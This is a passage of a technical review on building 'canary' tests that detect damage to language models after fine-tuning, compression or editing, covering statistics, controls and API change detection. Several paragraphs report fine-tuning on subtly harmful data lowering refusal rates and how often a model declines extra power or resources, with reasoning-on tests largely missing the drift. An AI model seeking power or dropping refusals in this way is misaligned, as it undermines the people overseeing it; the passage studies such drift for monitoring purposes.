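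The results form a table with a row for each task and a column for each document. In the simplest case, each entry is the product of two numbers:

forgetting of document j after task i ≈ aᵢ × bⱼ

Here aᵢ is how much forgetting the task causes and bⱼ is how easily the model forgets the document. Suppose one task causes forgetting of 0.1 on document A and 0.3 on document B. If another task causes 0.2 on A, the formula predicts 0.6 on B from that single measurement. A table that follows this pattern exactly has rank one. A rank-three table is the sum of three such patterns, so some tasks can do more harm to particular kinds of documents.

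In OLMo models with one and seven billion parameters, a single pattern explained more than half of the variation in forgetting, and three patterns explained at least 69%. Wang and Bagci's formula for compressed models also has this single-pattern (rank-one) form when retention is on a logarithmic scale. One skill's retention therefore predicts the others' once each skill's fragility is known, but only where skills fail in a stable order, as they mostly did for short answers.

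Jin and Ren used the patterns to predict forgetting after new tasks. The method, matrix completion, is similar to the way a streaming service predicts a new customer's ratings from a few films:

1. Fine-tune the model on many tasks, measure the forgetting of every item after each one, and estimate the patterns.
2. After fine-tuning on a new task, measure the forgetting of 30 randomly chosen items.
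3. Find the mixture of known patterns that best fits those 30 results, and use it to predict the forgetting of all the other items.

They tested this on OLMo-7B-Instruct by predicting which examples from its earlier instruction training the model would start getting wrong. The predictions had an F1 score of 58.2 out of 100, compared with 6.4 for random guessing. F1 combines the share of predicted losses that were real with the share of real losses that were predicted. For new tasks of an unfamiliar kind, the score was 42.9.

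A simpler model that just added one number for the task and one for the example scored 55.8 on familiar kinds of tasks, so most of the success seems to come from identifying examples that the model forgets easily, whatever it is learning.

These results suggest choosing canary items by how well they have predicted other losses, rather than by how complex they seem. But to do this, a developer would need results from many earlier fine-tunes of the same model. Newer models were also less predictable. Three patterns explained more than 88% of the variation in the older Pythia and MPT models, about 75% in OLMo-7B and about 65% in its successor, OLMo2.

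Forgetting a document also differs from losing a skill. When Jin and Ren mixed the examples most at risk of being forgotten back into the training data, the model forgot less of its old data than when they mixed in random examples. Its scores on separate benchmarks improved slightly in most cases, but the gains were not statistically significant.

### Overlap between gradients

A theory of why training on one task changes performance on others could help developers choose a canary without testing hundreds of models. *Local Edits, Global Spillover* (Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues) shows that these side effects depend on whether the old and new tasks use the weights in similar ways.

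A simple model has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. To raise its output for the input (1, 0) by 1, training adds 1 to w₁ and leaves w₂ unchanged. The output for (0, 1) stays the same, but the output for (10, 0) rises by 10, even though (10, 0) is much further from the training example than (0, 1) is. The gradient, which measures how much the output changes with each weight, points in the same direction for (1, 0) and (10, 0), and at right angles to that direction for (0, 1).

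The theorem extends this to more complex models. Leaving out some technical factors, it states that

spillover ≥ constant × γ² × average squared change on the training examples

Spillover is the average squared change in the model's outputs on other inputs. The training examples can move the weights in certain directions, and the overlap γ measures how strongly the outputs on those other inputs respond to the direction that affects them least. If γ is above zero, a successful edit must cause some spillover.

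The proof assumes training on a few examples with a squared-error loss and small weight changes. The guarantee weakens as the number of examples grows, and it covers any change in the outputs, including improvements. Awasthi and colleagues tested the theory on linear models and small neural networks, including one with a single attention layer, and found that spillover increased with the overlap. Penalizing weight changes made them smaller but didn't prevent the spillover.

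Gradient overlap has so far been a poor predictor of forgetting in a real language model. In OLMo-1B, Jin and Ren found a correlation of only 0.06 between forgetting and the overlap of gradients from new tasks and old documents. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives a minimum for the average change rather than a forecast for each document. An overlap measurement can also go out of date during training. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that fine-tuning rotates the directions to which a model's safety behaviour is sensitive, so a change that looks safe at the start can become harmful.

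### Distance moved by the weights

How far an intervention moves the weights is a poor guide to damage, though it would be simpler to measure than a canary skill. In 2026, *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* reported that models whose weights had moved a similar distance could differ greatly in how much general ability they kept. Joshi and colleagues likewise found that distance didn't separate harmful fine-tuning runs from harmless ones. Anand's matched noise moved the weights as far as the edits did but raised the AURC by only 0.005.

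Checking the layers one by one would not have helped either. MEMIT changed five layers of Qwen, and Anand applied each layer's change separately to the original model. No single change had much effect on the spread of the model's preferences, but all five together narrowed it by 38%.

Measurements of the weights can predict damage better for a single type of compression. Xu (2026), in *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics*, studied low-rank compression, which replaces a large weight matrix with the product of two thinner ones. Xu multiplied the compression ratio by the matrices' stable rank, a measure of how evenly their strength is spread over directions. This number predicted the loss of accuracy well in Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, with correlations of 0.89 for attention layers and 0.84 for feed-forward layers on configurations left out of the fit. A matrix with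 evenly spread strength has few weak directions to discard, so compression removes more of what the model uses. This reasoning doesn't apply to fine-tuning or knowledge edits, which add new directions to the weights instead of discarding old ones.

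## How to build a canary test and read its result

A canary test compares an original model with its altered copy on one narrow skill. The developer should settle the items, the scoring rules and the size of drop that counts as an alarm before the intervention, because it is tempting to adjust them once the results are in. The test then runs as follows:

1. Generate new items and run the original model on them several times to find the ones near the limit of its ability.
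2. Fix the prompt, the software and the decoding settings.
3. Run the original model twice more and the altered model at least once, all on the same items.
4. Score every answer both with and without the format requirements.
5. Count the items lost and gained, and check whether the difference is larger than chance would explain.
6. If it is, try to recover the skill.

### Choosing the items

Exam designers use item response theory to choose questions, and Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, applied it to language models. A model with ability θ solves an item of difficulty b with probability

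P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a measures how sharply success depends on ability. The information that the item gives about θ is a² × P × (1 − P), which is highest when P is one half.

If a is 1 and an intervention lowers the model's ability by 0.5, an item's success rate falls from 50% to 38%, or from 90% to 85% if the item was easier for the original model. A success rate of 99% falls only to 98.4%, so the score on a test made of such items would barely change. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) likewise notes that items nearly every model passes or fails use computing time without helping to tell models apart.

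Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, had another language model rate the answers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a seven-point scale. Quantizing Qwen to three bits lowered the rating by 0.1 points on simple word problems but by 1.1 on multi-step mathematics.

A developer can find suitable items by running the original model repeatedly with a little randomness. Kübler and colleagues did this ten times on MMLU-Pro and dropped the items that the model always solved or always failed. This removed almost half the benchmark but kept 86% of the answers that flipped in a four-bit version of the model and 89% of those that flipped with an eight-bit cache. The smaller set takes less compute to run, but it makes any loss look larger. For example, a net loss of 12 items is 3 percentage points on a 400-item test and 6 on a 200-item test.

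The runs used to choose items can't also serve as the baseline. Suppose a model solves each of 100 items half the time, and the developer keeps the 50 that the model happened to solve in one run. An unchanged model would solve only about 25 of them in the next run, which would look like severe damage.

Easier items, such as sums that the original model nearly always gets right, are safer only when the two models answer different batches. A mix of difficulties is still sensible, because the hardest items stop being informative once the altered model fails them all. Hofmann and colleagues choose each item based on the model's previous answers, which gave more valid and steadier results on MMLU with one fiftieth of the items. Their method is better suited to ranking many models than to comparing one model before and after a change, because the two versions may receive different items.

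### Running and scoring the test

The items should be new, because a model may have seen old ones in training. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) recommends building test sets after the training data has been collected.

Everything except the model should stay the same, including the chat template, the length limit, the hardware and whether the model reasons before it answers. Kaplan's second paper, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), measured an unmodified model on different server instances and got results that differed by up to about three percentage points. Always taking the most probable token removes most of the randomness. If the model has to sample its answers, running each item several times helps reduce the noise. Wang's *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that when two models answer the same questions, variation between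 repeated answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions does.

The format of a model's answers can affect its score more than the intervention does. Srivastava, Cao and Wang (2025), in *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models*, checked 100 GSM8K answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by hand and found 81 correct. A widely used automatic framework gave the same model a score of 22. Scoring each response separately for correctness and for the required format distinguishes wrong answers from formatting failures.

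### Comparing the same items before and after

Suppose the original model solves 360 of 400 items and the altered one solves 348, so accuracy falls from 90% to 87%.

| | Altered model right | Altered model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 342 | 18 |
| Original wrong | 6 | 34 |

McNemar's test ignores the 376 items on which the models agree and measures how unevenly the other 24 split:

(lost − gained)² / (lost + gained) = (18 − 6)² / 24 = 6.0

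If the intervention did no net harm, the probability of a split at least this uneven in either direction is about 0.014. Kübler and colleagues use the one-sided version of the test, which gives 0.011, the probability of at least 18 heads in 24 coin tosses.

Treating the runs as two separate samples of 400 gives a z of about 1.3 and a probability of about 0.18, so the developer would probably dismiss the drop as chance. But that calculation includes variation from one model getting harder items than the other, and here both models answered the same items. So its standard error for the difference is 2.3 points, compared with 1.2 for the paired calculation.

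The standard error also determines how small a change the test can reliably detect. Kaplan defines the smallest detectable change as 2.8 standard errors, the size that a two-sided test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time. In this example it is about 3.4 points, and halving it would take four times as many items. With only 100 items and the same share of changed answers, it would be about 7 points, so "no significant change" would offer little reassurance. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) advises stating the smallest detectable effect alongside every negative result.

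Those items have to be independent. Most questions in the drift study came in six wordings, but Kaplan counted each question as one item because a model that fails one wording will often fail the others.

### Testing several skills

Testing more skills raises the chance of a false alarm. If a developer tests five skills at the 5% level and none has changed, the chance of at least one alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, if the tests are independent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With five skills, each would need a p-value below 0.01 to raise an alarm, and the drop from 90% to 87% would no longer do so.

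Kübler and colleagues give three tests for whether anything got worse. The pooled test adds up the losses and gains of all skills and works best when the damage is widespread. The max-drop test takes the skill with the most lopsided split between losses and gains, and simulates how lopsided the worst skill would be by chance. Fisher's method combines the skills' separate probabilities and is a compromise between the other two.

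The choice of test can change the result. For Llama-3.1-8B with eight-bit weights, the pooled test found no significant damage (p = 0.21), while the max-drop test gave p = 0.014. The max-drop test may have detected damage to one skill, but the researchers tested 17 model versions, so one result like this could also be luck. If a developer raises an alarm whenever any of the three tests gives p < 0.05, the false-alarm rate can be up to 15%.

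### Controls

Running the unchanged model twice shows how much its results vary by chance. With sampled answers, Kaplan's unmodified Qwen got the same result in both runs on only 31 of 40 hard problems. Someone comparing one run of the original with one run of an altered model could easily mistake nine such changes for damage. In the drift study, 40 model versions answered every question twice. On questions about seeking power or resources, two versions showed a statistically significant difference between runs, which is as many as chance would produce.

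The code that runs the altered model can also cause a drop in scores. Kaplan's first study therefore included a control run with speculative decoding, in which a lower-precision copy of the model proposes tokens and the original accepts or replaces them. Mathematically, this method is guaranteed to give practically the same distribution of answers as the original model. The control exposed two software bugs that would otherwise have looked like losses of quality.

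Adding random noise of the same size as the change tests whether any change that large would have done the same harm. Anand used this control for knowledge edits. For fine-tuning, the closest equivalent is harmless training of the same length. In Kaplan's drift study, Qwen3.5-9B refused 87% of harmful requests before training, 79% after training on 6,000 correct medical answers, and 62% after training on 6,000 subtly harmful ones. The refusal rate fell by 25 points after the harmful training, but was only 16 points lower than after the harmless training. The 8-point drop after harmless training could be due to chance. This control helps to find the cause, but users would still experience the whole 25-point drop.

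Graded damage shows whether the canary responds at all and how early. The developer damages copies of the model in increasing amounts and checks that the score falls as the damage grows. A canary that stays level until MMLU collapses gives no early warning. Kaplan varied the harmful share of the medical training data and measured how often the model declined extra power or resources:

| Harmful share | Change with reasoning off | Change with reasoning on |
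|---|---|---|
| 25% | −4.7 points | 0.0 |
| 50% | −15.0 points | −0.9 |
| 75% | −30.4 points | −1.2 |
| 90% | −36.1 points | −8.7 |

With reasoning on, the test would have missed almost all the change up to a harmful share of 75%. The questions measure behaviour, not a skill such as arithmetic, but this result is still a good reason to test a canary with reasoning on and off.

A recovery test helps to rule out a changed habit as the explanation for a failed skill, and checking which answers come back helps to distinguish restored ability from new learning. *Damage Predicts Recovery* examined the errors of models compressed with encyclopedia text as the guide, then repeated the compression with financial text instead. The change corrected 53.2% of the errors on questions the original model had answered correctly, but only 15.6% of those on questions it had got wrong. Most of the benefit therefore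 looks like restored ability, although the questions the original model got wrong are also likely to be harder.

### Cheaper ways to notice a change

Some tests can detect that a model has changed without measuring any skill. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends a model the single letter "x" and requests one token of output and the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These numbers fluctuate slightly even when the model hasn't changed, so the test repeats the request, averages each token's log probability, and compares the averages from two periods. It then shuffles the results between the periods many times to estimate how often chance alone would produce a gap as large.

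Tracking log probabilities is very sensitive because they can shift without changing which token the model outputs. The researchers tested this method on 290 altered copies of five models, with graded amounts of noise, pruning and fine-tuning. It could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Its overall AUC, the chance that a changed model gets a higher change score than an unchanged one, was 0.915, compared with 0.878 for repeatedly asking 100 algebra questions from MMLU. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year with the letter "x" and $332 with the algebra questions. LoRA fine-tuning was hard to detect with any method because the same number of steps changed the weights far less.

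Many commercial services don't reveal log probabilities, so *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts where the two most likely first tokens are almost tied. With the randomness setting at zero, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on these prompts tiny rounding differences make it switch between the two. A slight change in the weights breaks the tie, and one of the tokens stops appearing.

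If the two tokens are equally likely, three samples from an unchanged model will all match each other a quarter of the time, so one prompt isn't enough. The chance of this happening on all five of five such prompts is about 0.1%. With five prompts and three samples of each, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year, about one thirtieth the cost of the next best method that sees only the output text. For a single fine-tuning step, the AUC was 0.87. In 23 days of monitoring 53 commercial services, the researchers found eight lasting changes. One matched a provider's public notice that it had replaced a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model with a different one.

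Neither method shows whether a change is harmful. There is no right answer to "x", so a shift in the next token can't count as better or worse. A fine-tuning step that improves the model would trigger the same alert as one that damages it. A developer who has just edited a model already knows it changed, so these detectors are more useful to customers, or to developers as an inexpensive hourly check for deciding when to run the canary.

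### When the canary's task enters the training data

A canary can warn of wider damage only if the intervention affects it and the other skills together. Training on the canary's task breaks that link, because it can repair the canary and leave the other skills damaged. New test items prevent the model from passing by memory, but they don't restore the link, because a model that has practised word problems, for example, will also do better on new ones.

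The text that guides compression can resemble the canary task and raise its score. *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (2025) reports that using code instead of general web text raised the score on HumanEval, a programming test, by 60%. If code guided the pruning, a programming canary would make the pruned model look healthier than a canary for any other skill would.

Recovery training can also make a canary unreliable. After a pruned Qwen model regained much of its GSM8K score by training on similar problems, that score no longer indicated how well its other abilities had survived. Srivastava and colleagues show how narrow such a recovery can be. They tested a Llama-3.1-8B model whose developers had removed half the weights, fine-tuned it on GSM8K and stored it in eight bits. It solved 61% of the problems when told to think step by step, but none when the prompt contained worked examples.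 A related pruned model replied to one prompt with worked examples only by inviting the reader to leave a comment. On science and commonsense questions, pruned models often wrote text unrelated to the question.

Neither GSM8K fine-tuning nor pruning is the only possible cause. A version of the pruned model listed without GSM8K fine-tuning also fell, from 60% with a step-by-step prompt to 10% with five worked examples. An unpruned Llama-2 trained on GSM8K couldn't sort even eight numbers.

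Training on the test items themselves inflates scores further. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), adding three copies of six benchmarks to a model's training data raised its average score on them to 53.3%, compared with 42.5% for a model trained on a similar amount of clean data. Ordinary training records would not reveal this, because training error falls and scores rise as they do when a model improves. A developer should therefore keep at least one canary skill out of all guiding, recovery and training data, and replace that skill if it leaks into any of them.

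### Reading the result

The table applies when both models answered the same items under the same settings. The "plain score" counts right answers regardless of format.

| Canary result | Format result | Recovery result | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop no larger than between two runs of the original | Same in both scores | Not needed | Noise, or a loss too small for the test to detect |
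| Many flips, but equal gains and losses | Same in both scores | Not needed | Noise if the original flips as often; otherwise changed answers with no net loss |
| Plain score steady, strict score down | Right answers in the wrong format | A reminder or example of the format helps | Changed habit |
| Plain score down | Both scores down | A new prompt or unrelated training restores it | Changed habit; the ability survived |
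| Plain score down | Both scores down | Only practice on the same task restores it | Unclear; the model may have relearned the skill |
| Plain score down | Both scores down | Several different remedies fail | Lost ability |
| Steady or up after training on the task | Any | Any | No evidence about other skills |

In the 400-item example, suppose 14 of the 18 lost answers contain the right number in the wrong template. The plain score then has 4 losses and 6 gains, so the apparent damage to arithmetic is a formatting problem. If all 18 numbers are wrong and stay wrong after several kinds of retraining, the model has probably lost some of its ability to calculate, and the developer should test its other skills before releasing it.
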